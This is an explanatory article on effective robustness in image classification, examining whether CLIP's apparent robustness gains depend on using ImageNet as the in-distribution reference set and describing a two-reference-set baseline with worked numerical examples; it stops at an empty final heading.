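# Whether effective robustness gains depend on the choice of in-distribution test set

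## Effective robustness and the dispute over ImageNet as the reference

Effective robustness is the accuracy a machine-learning model reaches on data unlike its training data, minus the accuracy expected from its score on data like its training data. Researchers apply the measure mostly to image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list ("payphone", "rocking chair"). Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, after finding that many reported gains in robustness were just gains in general accuracy. A year later, a new kind of model, trained on captioned images from the web, seemed to have far more effective robustness than earlier models, and researchers have disagreed since about how much of that advantage is real.

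### The accuracy trend and the baseline

Measuring effective robustness requires two test sets. The *reference set* is used to measure the model's ordinary accuracy. In the simplest case, it contains images the model has not seen, from the same source as the training images. The *shifted test set* has the same classes, but its images were collected differently or are in another style. Papers call these the "in-distribution" (ID) and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) test sets. The shifts discussed here are natural, meaning that nobody altered the images by adding noise or blur.

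Comparing models by their shifted accuracy alone does not work, as an example from Taori and colleagues shows. One model scores 80% on the reference set and 75% on the shifted set, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted set because it is the better classifier in general, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two sets, compared with 5 for the first model.

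Measuring effective robustness requires knowing how much shifted accuracy a given reference accuracy normally brings. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted reference accuracy against shifted accuracy for large collections of models and found that the points fell close to a straight line, here called the *accuracy trend*. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested on a later re-creation of its test set, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation (R² = 0.996). In more detailed experiments on smaller image sets, changing the network design, training for longer or adding more images from the same source moved a model along the line. The trend does not always hold, however. In tests on tissue slides, models with 95% reference accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a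 new hospital.

The line is straight only after the accuracies are rescaled. A one-point gain is a bigger change near the ends of the percentage scale than in the middle. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% reduces them by only 2%. The *logit* transformation accounts for this by replacing an accuracy x with the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which ranges from minus infinity to plus infinity. Miller and colleagues mostly use the probit, a similar transformation based on the normal distribution, and report that either scaling makes the trend more precise.

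A straight line on logit axes gives the *baseline*, the function that predicts shifted accuracy from reference accuracy. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it as

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where expit undoes the logit and turns the result back into an accuracy. Linear regression over a set of models, the *baseline population*, supplies the slope w and the offset b. Taori and colleagues used only "standard" models for this, 78 of them, with no special robustness technique and no training data beyond ImageNet. The effective robustness of any model f is then what the baseline leaves unexplained:

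ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(reference accuracy of f)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that w = 1 and b = −0.693. Since 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, the baseline predicts that the odds of a right answer are half as high on the shifted set. A model with 75% reference accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, so the baseline predicts odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60% accuracy. If the model scores 68% on the shifted set, its effective robustness is 8 percentage points. A model with 90% reference accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, so the prediction is 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. If that model scores 80%, its effective robustness is −1.8 points, although its accuracy on the shifted set is 12 points higher than the first model's.

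Taori and colleagues point out that a technique can raise effective robustness (ρ) while lowering accuracy on both test sets, so they also check whether it raises accuracy on the shifted test set.

### CLIP and the data sets

An ordinary image classifier learns from images with class labels. CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from images paired with accompanying text. The original version used 400 million pairs. One network turns the image into a list of numbers and another does the same for the text. Training makes the two lists more similar when the image and text belong together and less similar when they do not. The term "image-text model" covers CLIP and the models other developers have since built in the same way.

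A model such as CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples, which is called *zero-shot* classification. According to OpenAI's announcement of CLIP, the user only needs to supply the names of the categories. Each name is put into a phrase such as "a photo of a payphone", and the phrase that best matches the image gives the prediction. A zero-shot CLIP model can therefore be tested on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labelled images, whereas the classifiers it is compared with have usually been trained only on those images.

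Three training sets and five shifted test sets recur in the dispute.

| Data set | Use | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Training; its test set is the usual reference set | About 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes, a large part of them from Flickr |
| YFCC-15M | Training | About 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions |
| LAION-15M | Training | 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of web images and their alt-texts |
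| ImageNet-V2 | Shifted test | A re-creation of the ImageNet test set that closely follows the original procedure |
| ImageNet-R | Shifted test | Renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Shifted test | Black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes |
| ObjectNet | Shifted test | Objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles; 113 classes overlap with ImageNet |
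| ImageNet-A | Shifted test | Unaltered photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, got wrong |

When a shifted test set covers only some of the reference set's classes, researchers normally compute reference accuracy on just those classes so that the two accuracies are comparable.

ImageNet-A needs separate handling because a single straight line cannot describe how accuracy on it relates to accuracy on ImageNet. It contains only images that one particular network misclassified, so the trend bends sharply at that network's ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that models below that accuracy scored near chance on ImageNet-A, while above it each extra percentage point on ImageNet brought at least eight on ImageNet-A. Shi and colleagues leave the dataset out.

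### The claims in dispute

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some technique meant to make them robust. Those techniques did little or nothing on re-collected test sets such as ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. The models that rose above the trend were mainly ones trained on much more data, and their gains on ImageNet-V2 were small: 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000, 1.5 for several trained on a billion Instagram images, and 1.1 for one that used 300 million images from a Google collection. Another network trained on the same Google collection fell 0.23 points below the trend. The gains on ImageNet-R were much larger, up to 29.1 points, but Taori and colleagues cautioned that the extra training data might contain renditions of the kind ImageNet lacks.

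CLIP's gains were much larger. Radford and colleagues used the same framework and reported high effective robustness for their zero-shot models on several shifted test sets. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while the CLIP models lose about 6. For models of equal ImageNet accuracy, that is a difference of about six points in effective robustness, compared with the one or two points gained on ImageNet-V2 by training on a billion extra images.

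CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in several ways at once, so Fang and colleagues tried to find which difference explained its gain in effective robustness. They built a data set, ImageNet-Captions, by recovering the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained a CLIP model on the images with captions and an ordinary classifier on the same images with labels. On most of the shifted sets, the two kinds of model followed roughly the same trend and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP, which indicated that language was not the source of the gain.

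Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the web images and removing most of the language. They trained a network on the YFCC-15M images alone, then taught it the ImageNet classes using the roughly 11% of images whose titles or descriptions contained exactly one class name. This network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, while a CLIP model trained on the full captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness. Further tests ruled out prompt wording and CLIP's training objective as explanations for its robustness, and earlier work had already ruled out the number of images. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution, meaning the kind of images a model learns from, determines CLIP's robustness almost exclusively.

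In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources of web data, including YFCC, LAION, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock, to see which made the models more robust. No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch and a collection of Reddit images did best on ObjectNet, while accuracy on ImageNet-V2 followed the same line against ImageNet accuracy for all six. Mixing YFCC with LAION produced a line between their separate ones, even when the mixture was twice as large as either source alone.

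All four groups make a persuasive case, through careful experiments, that the data matter and the captions by themselves do not, but they all measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues established that models trained on ImageNet pictures stay near the ImageNet line and models trained on other pictures rise above it. This could happen because varied web images make a model robust, or because the ImageNet test understates how good a model trained on other pictures is.

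The mathematics in Nguyen and colleagues' paper leaves room for both readings. They analyse a simplified two-class problem in which the slope of the accuracy trend, on probit axes, comes out as a ratio:

slope = (similarity of training data to shifted set × ease of shifted set) / (similarity of training data to reference set × ease of reference set)

The result includes neither the number of training examples nor the training method, which fits what Miller and colleagues had observed. Nguyen and colleagues use it to explain why mixtures of training data fall between their individual sources. It also implies that a source of training data can produce a steeper line either by resembling the shifted set more or by resembling the reference set less, though only the first would reasonably count as robustness.

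Miller and colleagues warned in 2021 that "in-distribution" changes its meaning once a model has trained on other data as well. Nguyen and colleagues concede that the term's meaning is unclear for models trained on general web data. They propose treating robustness as consistency between two related test sets, whatever the model trained on. People classify ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 images about equally well, and an ideal model should too.

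That answer is fair for how far accuracy falls between two named test sets, but effective robustness measures distance from a line fitted to models that all trained on ImageNet and took their reference test on new images from the same source. A zero-shot CLIP model had no such advantage. If its ImageNet score is lower for that reason, its predicted accuracy is lower too, and the gap above the prediction widens with no change in accuracy on the shifted images. In the invented example above, raising the first model's reference accuracy from 75% to 80% lifts the prediction from 60% to 66.7% and cuts its effective robustness from 8 points to 1.3.

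Shi and colleagues raised this objection directly in 2023. They reported that the apparent advantage can switch from one group of models to the other when the reference set changes, and they proposed a baseline that uses two reference sets. Later work still relies on ImageNet alone in places. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) measures the high effective robustness of OpenAI's models against a baseline in ImageNet accuracy, and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses ImageNet as CLIP's in-distribution benchmark. Others have questioned the shifted test sets instead. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) suggests that overlap between training and test data may account for part of CLIP's reported robustness. The dispute over the reference set is about whether a point above the line shows robustness or only that the reference set suits one group of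 models better.

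## How one reference set can create or reverse a gain

Models trained on ImageNet have an advantage on the ImageNet test set because its images come from the same source as their training images. Image-text models trained on other images lack this advantage, so a baseline fitted to ImageNet models can underestimate their out-of-distribution accuracy. The gap between their actual and predicted accuracy then counts as effective robustness.

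### How much the training source moves a score

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, shows the size of the effect by comparing two versions of the same network. Both were trained with CLIP's method, one on a filtered part of YFCC and the other on an equally large sample of OpenAI's own web data. Their average zero-shot scores across a broad set of classification tests were almost equal, at 29.6% and 30.0%, but their scores on individual tests often differed widely. The YFCC model scored 19.9% on a test of bird species, compared with 4.5% for the other model, and 3.8% on a test of car models, compared with 10.9%. Radford and colleagues suspect that these gaps reflect how many relevant pictures each training set contains, since birds are a common subject for photographers.

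ImageNet was one of the tests, and there the YFCC model led by 31.3% to 27.6%. To see what such a difference does to a prediction, take the baseline that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, published along with ImageNet-V2. They used plain percentages instead of logits:

ImageNet-V2 accuracy = 1.11 × ImageNet accuracy − 20.2 points

A difference of 3.7 points on ImageNet therefore changes the predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy by 4.1 points. That is about twice the 2.1 points of effective robustness that training on 11,000 ImageNet classes added on the same test set.

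Even a careful replication of a test set can produce quite different scores. Recht and colleagues collected new images from Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had, used a similar range of upload dates and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. Accuracy was still 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. When they selected only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, scores returned almost exactly to the original levels. If selection details matter this much within one source, the ImageNet test set is unlikely to provide a fair comparison between models trained on ImageNet and models trained on data from another source.

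Radford and colleagues expected zero-shot models to have more effective robustness for a closely related reason. A model that never trained on ImageNet cannot exploit patterns that hold only in ImageNet, so its score there should carry over better to other images. On this view, the ImageNet models' advantage on ImageNet is a weakness, because it rests partly on patterns that fail elsewhere, and comparison with the baseline correctly reveals it. But if ImageNet models are fragile, they should still look fragile when the reference set is something other than ImageNet.

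### The reversal between ImageNet and YFCC

Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. The ImageNet group contained both ordinary classifiers and CLIP models trained on ImageNet pictures with template captions such as "A photo of a payphone". For a second reference set, they held back some YFCC images from training and labelled them automatically. They then plotted ImageNet-V2 accuracy against accuracy on each reference set, ImageNet and YFCC, and fitted a separate line to each group of models.

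With ImageNet as the reference, the line for the YFCC models lay above the line for the ImageNet models, except at extremely low accuracies. Fang and colleagues had taken this pattern as evidence that training on YFCC makes models more robust. With YFCC as the reference, the line for the ImageNet models was mostly on top, even though each model's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was the same in both plots.

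Shi and colleagues attribute both results to the mismatch between training data and reference set. In each plot, the models that look robust are those that were not trained on the reference distribution. They found the same reversal with much smaller images. On CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set for the ten-class CIFAR-10 data, models trained on ImageNet were more accurate than CIFAR-10 models with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy, but less accurate than CIFAR-10 models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

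This reversal did not occur on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings and other renditions. The YFCC models were ahead when ImageNet was the reference and about level with the ImageNet models when YFCC was the reference.

### How equally robust models can swap places

A simplified model shows why the two plots can disagree even when neither group is more robust. Let X and Y be a model's accuracies on two reference sets and Z its accuracy on the shifted set, all on the logit scale. Suppose that every model, whatever it trained on, obeys the same rule:

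Z = wx · X + wy · Y + b

The weights wx and wy are positive, so doing better on either reference set goes with doing better on the shifted set. On a three-dimensional plot, all the models lie on one plane, so none has effective robustness relative to it.

The groups differ only in which reference set suits them. Write this as Y = X + a, where a is constant within a group. A group trained on the source of X does relatively badly on Y and has a low value, a_A. A group trained on the source of Y has a high value, a_B. Someone who measures only X sees the rule with Y replaced by X + a:

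Z = (wx + wy) · X + wy · a + b

Both groups then follow lines of the same slope, but group B's line is higher by wy · (a_B − a_A). Someone who measures only Y replaces X by Y − a:

Z = (wx + wy) · Y − wx · a + b

Now group B's line is lower by wx · (a_B − a_A). Each reference set produces an apparent gain for the group that did not train on it.

With invented numbers, let wx = 0.6, wy = 0.4 and b = −0.5. Model A has X = 1 and Y = 0, and model B has X = 0 and Y = 1. Converted back to percentages, their accuracies are:

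| Model | First reference set (X) | Second reference set (Y) | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73.1% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| B | 50.0% | 73.1% | 47.5% |

On the first reference set, group A's line is Z = X − 0.9, which predicts a shifted accuracy of 28.9% for a model with B's score of 50%. B reaches 47.5%, so it appears to have 18.6 points of effective robustness. On the second reference set, group B's line is Z = Y − 1.1, which predicts 25.0% for a model with A's score. A reaches 52.5%, so it appears to have 27.5 points. Both models lie exactly on the plane used to generate the numbers, so neither gain is real under that rule.

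A reversal can occur even when one group is truly more robust than the other. Suppose group B has a true advantage, r, which adds to Z regardless of the model's scores on the reference sets. B's lead is then wy · (a_B − a_A) + r on the first plot and r − wx · (a_B − a_A) on the second. The two plots put different groups ahead if r is smaller than wx · (a_B − a_A), which is 1.2 in the example. If r is 0.5, model B's shifted accuracy rises by 12.4 points to 59.9%. Although this 12.4-point gain is real, B appears to be 31.0 points above group A's line with the first reference set and 15.2 points below it with the second.

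The ImageNet-R result is ambiguous for the same reason. If the YFCC models' lead disappears when YFCC is the reference, they may have no true advantage, and ImageNet accuracy may have almost no weight in predicting ImageNet-R accuracy once YFCC accuracy is known (wx near zero). Or ImageNet accuracy may matter, but a real advantage for the YFCC models happens to cancel its effect. Two plots that each use one reference set cannot distinguish these cases.

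### Adding ImageNet to CLIP's training data

If the mismatch creates part of CLIP's apparent gain, training CLIP on some ImageNet images should shrink the gain, even if CLIP gets no worse on shifted images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) trained the models needed to check this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, although they were studying the effect of removing training images that resemble the test images. Their starting points were two CLIP models. They trained one on LAION-200M, which was made by removing near-duplicates from a 400-million-pair LAION collection, and the other on LAION-200M plus ImageNet's training images, each captioned "a photo of a" followed by its class name. The 1.14 million added images made up 0.6% of the combined data.

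Accuracy rose from 62.12% to 68.66% on ImageNet and almost as much on ImageNet-V2, from 54.16% to 59.7%, but changed little on the other shifted sets. The table gives these accuracies and a rough estimate of each model's effective robustness. The estimate uses as its baseline a line of slope 1 on logit axes, drawn through a ResNet-101, the only ordinary ImageNet classifier that Mayilvahanan and colleagues list for comparison.

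| Shifted test set | Accuracy, LAION-200M only | Accuracy, ImageNet added | Effective robustness, LAION-200M only | Effective robustness, ImageNet added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 54.16% | 59.7% | 6.2 points | 4.5 points |
| ImageNet-R | 72.63% | 72.9% | 48.4 points | 42.9 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.61% | 50.21% | 33.0 points | 30.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 44.80% | 43.99% | 22.9 points | 16.8 points |

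Effective robustness falls on all four sets, although accuracy falls only on ObjectNet, by less than a point. On ImageNet-R, accuracy rises very slightly, but effective robustness falls by 5.4 points because predicted accuracy rises from 24.3% to 30.0%.

A line through one model is a crude baseline, and a different slope would change the size of the differences, but baselines fitted to many ImageNet models give the same direction of change. With the formula from Recht and colleagues, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 falls from 5.4 to 3.7 points, the same drop as in the table. *Interpreting CLIP* gives a baseline for the average of five shifted sets, the four in the table plus ImageNet-A, with a slope of 0.76 and an offset of −1.49 on logit axes. CLIP's average accuracy on the five rises from 48.4% to 50.0% when ImageNet is added to its training data. The baseline's prediction rises more,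 from 24.7% to 29.0%, so effective robustness falls from 23.7 to 21.0 points.

Near-duplicates in ImageNet's training data might explain part of the 6.5-point rise in ImageNet accuracy, but they cannot explain all of it. Only 1,336 of the 50,000 test images (2.7%) have one, and the first model presumably classified many of those images correctly anyway. Accuracy also rose by 5.5 points on ImageNet-V2, where only 10 of the 10,000 images have a near-duplicate in ImageNet's training data. Most of the improvement must have come from learning what ImageNet-like pictures and labels look like.

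The uneven pattern fits the simplified model. Adding ImageNet raised X by 0.29 on the logit scale. If accuracy on LAION-like images stayed the same, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not measure, dividing the change in Z by 0.29 gives an estimated wx of about 0.8 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.05 for ImageNet-R. On these estimates, ImageNet-V2 behaves much like a second ImageNet test, while success on ImageNet-R depends on skills that the extra ImageNet training barely improved. A weight near zero on ImageNet-R would also explain why the YFCC models' lead there disappeared but did not reverse, though two single training runs on a different web collection are weak evidence for it.

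The gain fell by only 2.7 of its 23.7 points, but the remaining 21 are not necessarily real, because the experiment removed only part of the mismatch. CLIP had now been trained on ImageNet images, but the ImageNet classifiers behind the baseline had still not been trained on LAION images. In the simplified model, the apparent gain depends on the difference between the groups, a_B − a_A. Adding ImageNet lowered a_B slightly and left a_A unchanged.

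### Adapting CLIP to ImageNet

Radford and colleagues had already found a larger effect of the same kind by adapting CLIP after training. They left the trained image network unchanged and fitted a logistic regression classifier to its outputs on ImageNet's labelled training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, from 76.2% to 85.4%, which they equate with about three years of progress in the field. Average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. The largest drops were on renditions (ImageNet-R, 4.7 points) and ObjectNet (3.8 points). Sketches cost the adapted model 2.8 points and ImageNet-A cost it 1.9, while accuracy on two sets of video frames barely changed. Accuracy rose clearly only on ImageNet-V2, from 70.1% to 75.9%.

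Radford and colleagues concluded that most of CLIP's effective robustness disappears with full training on ImageNet labels. They asked whether the adapted model was exploiting spurious patterns in ImageNet but had no confident answer. Whatever the answer, much of the loss occurs because a higher ImageNet score raises the accuracy that the baseline predicts on shifted sets. On ImageNet-V2, the formula from Recht and colleagues gives an effective robustness of 5.7 points before adaptation and 1.3 after, although the adapted model is 5.8 points more accurate on that test set. Over the same five shifted sets as before, accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points, while the prediction from the baseline in *Interpreting CLIP* rose by 11 points, from 35% to 46%. The higher ImageNet score therefore accounts for nearly nine tenths of the decline in effective robustness.

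Some models show the effect with no change in shifted accuracy. *Interpreting CLIP* reports results for three CLIP models of different sizes, all trained on LAION-400M, before and after further training of the network on ImageNet. Each model's average accuracy over the five shifted sets stayed the same to the nearest point. The middle-sized model stayed at 56% while its ImageNet accuracy rose from 67% to 80%, which cut its effective robustness from about 28 points to about 17. A smaller model trained on YFCC improved from 18% to 30% on the shifted sets, but its effective robustness still fell from about 7 points to about 1.

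*Interpreting CLIP* also uses a simpler measure, the share of a model's ImageNet accuracy that it keeps on the shifted sets, and reaches similar conclusions. This measure has the same weakness, since ImageNet accuracy is the denominator. For the model that stayed at 56%, the share falls from 84% to 70%. The paper acknowledges Shi and colleagues' finding that no group of models stands out once YFCC serves as an additional reference, and gives this as its reason for staying with shifts away from ImageNet. On those shifts, most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust than fine-tuned models or ordinary classifiers. The paper's robustness results are therefore relative to ImageNet accuracy.

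Radford and colleagues also fitted classifiers to CLIP's outputs using only a few labelled ImageNet images per class. With 16 images per class, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but did worse on the shifted sets. Since the two have the same ImageNet accuracy, they have the same predicted accuracy on the shifted sets, and their difference in effective robustness is entirely a difference in actual accuracy there. Zero-shot CLIP may lead because it has a true advantage, the r of the simplified model, or because it is better on web pictures in general than a classifier fitted to ImageNet labels. The second explanation would show up as a higher Y at the same X, so telling the two apart requires measuring Y.

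## Building and fitting a baseline on two reference sets

Measuring Y requires a test set made from the kind of web images that CLIP models train on. Shi and colleagues build one and use it alongside ImageNet, in a baseline that takes two accuracies instead of one. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on the second reference set, the predicted shifted accuracy is

β(x, y) = expit(wx · logit(x) + wy · logit(y) + b)

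This is the same plane as in the simplified model, but with weights estimated from real models. Effective robustness is still the actual shifted accuracy minus the plane's prediction. Setting wy to zero gives the single-reference baseline. Shi and colleagues chose a plane because the ImageNet and YFCC models lay close to one when they plotted all three accuracies on logit axes.

### Turning captions into a reference set

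Each training distribution needs its own reference set, so that every model can be tested on images like those in its training data. ImageNet already has one. YFCC and LAION have captions but no class labels, so Shi and colleagues search the text for ImageNet class names and keep an image only if its text matches exactly one class. They search the users' tags in YFCC and the whole caption in LAION, which has no tags. Tags are a sensible choice for YFCC, whose images come from Flickr. When Fang and colleagues recovered the Flickr text of ImageNet images, the tags matched the right class for 74% of the images, the titles for 52% and the descriptions for 29%.

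Text matching produces classes of very uneven size. In Fang and colleagues' labelled version of YFCC, the rarest class had one image and the most common had 280,351. A test set with those proportions would mostly measure accuracy on a few common objects. Shi and colleagues therefore use only classes with at least 100 matched images and take 50 from each. This gives 22,550 images in 451 classes for YFCC and 20,400 in 408 classes for LAION. They keep these images out of the training data.

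The weak point is the labels, because a class name in a caption does not guarantee that the object is in the picture or that the word has the meaning ImageNet gives it. ImageNet's "kite" is a bird of prey, but a web photo captioned with that word may well show a toy. A CLIP model trained on such captions can match the toy to the word and be scored as correct, while an ImageNet classifier trained only on the bird sense is scored as wrong. Such errors raise y for caption-trained models without improving their accuracy on the shifted test set. The baseline then predicts too high an accuracy for these models and understates their effective robustness. With the invented weight wy = 0.4 from the earlier example, a rise in y from 50% to 56% caused by label errors adds about 2.5 points to a prediction near 50%.

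Random labelling errors cause a different problem. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier scores only about 90%. This limit narrows the gaps between the best models' scores and can make a linear trend curve.

Shi and colleagues accept that human labels would be better but argue that automatic labels already give reasonable results. The good fit of their plane only partly supports this, because a plane can also fit well when all caption-trained models share a bias. Checking a sample of the labels by hand would be a more direct test.

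*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) uses stricter matching to build LAIONet, a caption-based counterpart to ImageNet. Each caption must contain a name for the class and also be similar enough to a text describing the class, which should exclude many of the toy kites. Models that did well on ImageNet still lost 7 to 10 points on a version built from the most similar captions. This may be because pictures within a class vary more in LAIONet than in ImageNet. A low score for ImageNet models on a caption-based test set therefore does not prove that the labels are bad.

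### Restricting the test sets to shared classes

All the accuracies in a fit should cover the same classes, as with a single reference set, so Shi and colleagues drop every class that is missing from at least one of the test sets.

This can remove a lot of data. If text matching covers ObjectNet's 113 ImageNet classes at about the same rate as other classes, roughly 50 of them remain once YFCC or LAION is added. At 50 images per class, the second reference set shrinks to about 2,500 images, and a model's accuracy on it has a standard error of about one percentage point, compared with 0.3 points on the full YFCC set.

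The remaining classes are also the ones that appear most often in captions, so the results cover common objects, and the accuracies are not comparable with published ImageNet scores. Taori and colleagues had restricted ImageNet in the same way for their single-reference baselines. They repeated their plots with accuracy on all 1,000 classes and found that the restriction had not skewed their results, which is somewhat reassuring.

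### Training models whose two accuracies vary separately

Estimating two weights requires a baseline population of models whose accuracies on the two reference sets do not simply rise and fall together. In the earlier example, suppose the population contains only ImageNet models, and each scores exactly 1 lower on Y than on X, as model A does. All three planes below fit these models perfectly but make very different predictions for model B, which scores 50% on the first reference set, 73.1% on the second and 47.5% on the shifted set.

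| Plane | Predicted shifted accuracy of B | Effective robustness of B |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0.6X + 0.4Y − 0.5 | 47.5% | 0 points |
| Z = X − 0.9 | 28.9% | 18.6 points |
| Z = Y + 0.1 | 75.0% | −27.5 points |

Adding models trained only on the other dataset makes it possible to estimate the weights, but the estimates then depend entirely on the gap between the two groups of models, so a real advantage of one group could be mistaken for a larger weight. Shi and colleagues therefore vary the training data in two ways.

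They train some models on random samples of a single dataset, containing 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of its images. This should spread the models along the accuracy trend without moving them off it, as it did in Miller and colleagues' experiments on smaller image sets. Taori and colleagues had found the same on ImageNet-V2 after cutting ImageNet's training set to as little as 1/32 of its size.

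Other models train on mixtures of a share λ of one dataset and a share 1 − λ of the other. For ImageNet with YFCC or LAION, λ is 0.01, 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5. The captioned datasets are about 12 times as large as ImageNet, so taking half of each gives about 0.6 million ImageNet images and 7.5 million captioned ones. Mixtures should fill the space between the two groups, because Nguyen and colleagues found that the accuracy trend moves smoothly from YFCC's line to LAION's as the proportions change.

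The classifiers are ResNets in three sizes, plus three vision transformers already trained on ImageNet. The CLIP models use the two larger ResNets. The YFCC comparison has 103 models, made up of the 36 ImageNet models and 13 YFCC models from the earlier plots and 54 models trained on mixed data. The LAION comparison has 107 models, of which 37 were trained on ImageNet, 14 on LAION and 56 on mixed data.

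Shi and colleagues discard CLIP models that score below 5% on ImageNet. They give no reason, but it may be that very weak models would add a lot of noise to the fit, since going from 1% to 2% is as large a step on the logit scale as going from 50% to 67%.

The population must also include models as accurate as those the baseline will be used to judge. Even a CLIP model trained on all of YFCC-15M reaches only about half the ImageNet accuracy of OpenAI's best zero-shot model. Some ImageNet classifiers in the population match OpenAI's model on ImageNet, but probably none also matches it on captioned web images. Judging OpenAI's model therefore means extending the plane into a region with little or no data.

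### What the mixtures contribute

To see how much the mixtures matter, Shi and colleagues fitted the planes with and without them. For the mixed-data models, the table shows the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shifted test set | ImageNet+YFCC models, left out of the fit | ImageNet+YFCC models, included | ImageNet+LAION models, left out of the fit | ImageNet+LAION models, included |
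|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 1.19 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.98 | 0.94 | 2.62 | 2.03 |
| ObjectNet | 1.73 | 0.95 | 2.91 | 1.47 |

On ImageNet-V2, a plane fitted only to single-dataset models predicts the mixed ones almost as well as a plane fitted to both, so Shi and colleagues fairly describe the differences there as not large. On ObjectNet, however, leaving the mixtures out roughly doubles the error for the ImageNet+LAION models, from 1.47 to 2.91 points.

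Some increase is unavoidable, because a plane fits the models used to fit it better than those left out. But a plane has only three parameters, so a doubling suggests either that the single-dataset models do not determine the weights precisely or that the true surface is curved. The ObjectNet results show some sign of a curve, with the mixed models averaging slightly below the final plane and both single-dataset groups slightly above it. The ablation does not report the CLIP models' effective robustness when the mixed models are left out of the fit, which is the number that matters most for the dispute.

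### Fitting the plane and reading the residuals

Ordinary least squares fits the baseline to the logit-transformed accuracies, finding the wx, wy and b that minimise the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted Z.

Shi and colleagues fit the baseline to all the models so that it would not favour those trained on one dataset, whereas Taori and colleagues used only standard ImageNet models. Zero effective robustness therefore means average for the whole population. Least squares makes the differences from the plane average exactly zero on the logit scale, so if some models are above the plane, others must be below it. More than half of each population trained on mixtures, so those models strongly influence where zero lies.

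Shi and colleagues judge the quality of their two-reference fits by R², the share of variation explained, and by the mean absolute error (MAE):

| Shifted test set | R², ImageNet and YFCC | MAE, ImageNet and YFCC | R², ImageNet and LAION | MAE, ImageNet and LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.999 | 0.54 | 0.999 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.965 | 1.30 | 0.982 | 1.32 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.945 | 1.31 | 0.937 | 2.10 |
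| ObjectNet | 0.936 | 1.98 | 0.906 | 2.38 |

Adding a second predictor to a least-squares fit can never lower R², so a higher R² than with one reference set is weak evidence by itself that the second set improves the baseline. The size of the increase is stronger evidence, and the baseline's accuracy on models left out of the fit is stronger still.

The MAE helps in judging whether a model's effective robustness is large relative to the baseline's usual error. With the same invented weights, a model with 70% accuracy on ImageNet and 60% on the second reference set has logits of 0.85 and 0.41, so the predicted Z is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.41 − 0.5 = 0.17, or 54.3% accuracy. If the model actually scores 57%, its effective robustness is 2.7 points. That would be about five times the average error on ImageNet-V2, but close to the average error on ObjectNet in the LAION comparison.

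Differences also look smaller in percentage points when accuracy is low. A model that is 0.2 above the plane on the logit scale gains 5 points if its predicted accuracy is 50%, but only 1.9 points if its predicted accuracy is 10%. Models trained on small samples have low accuracies and therefore small residuals in percentage points, so including them in an average can make a group look closer to the plane than its best models are.

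### When the method applies

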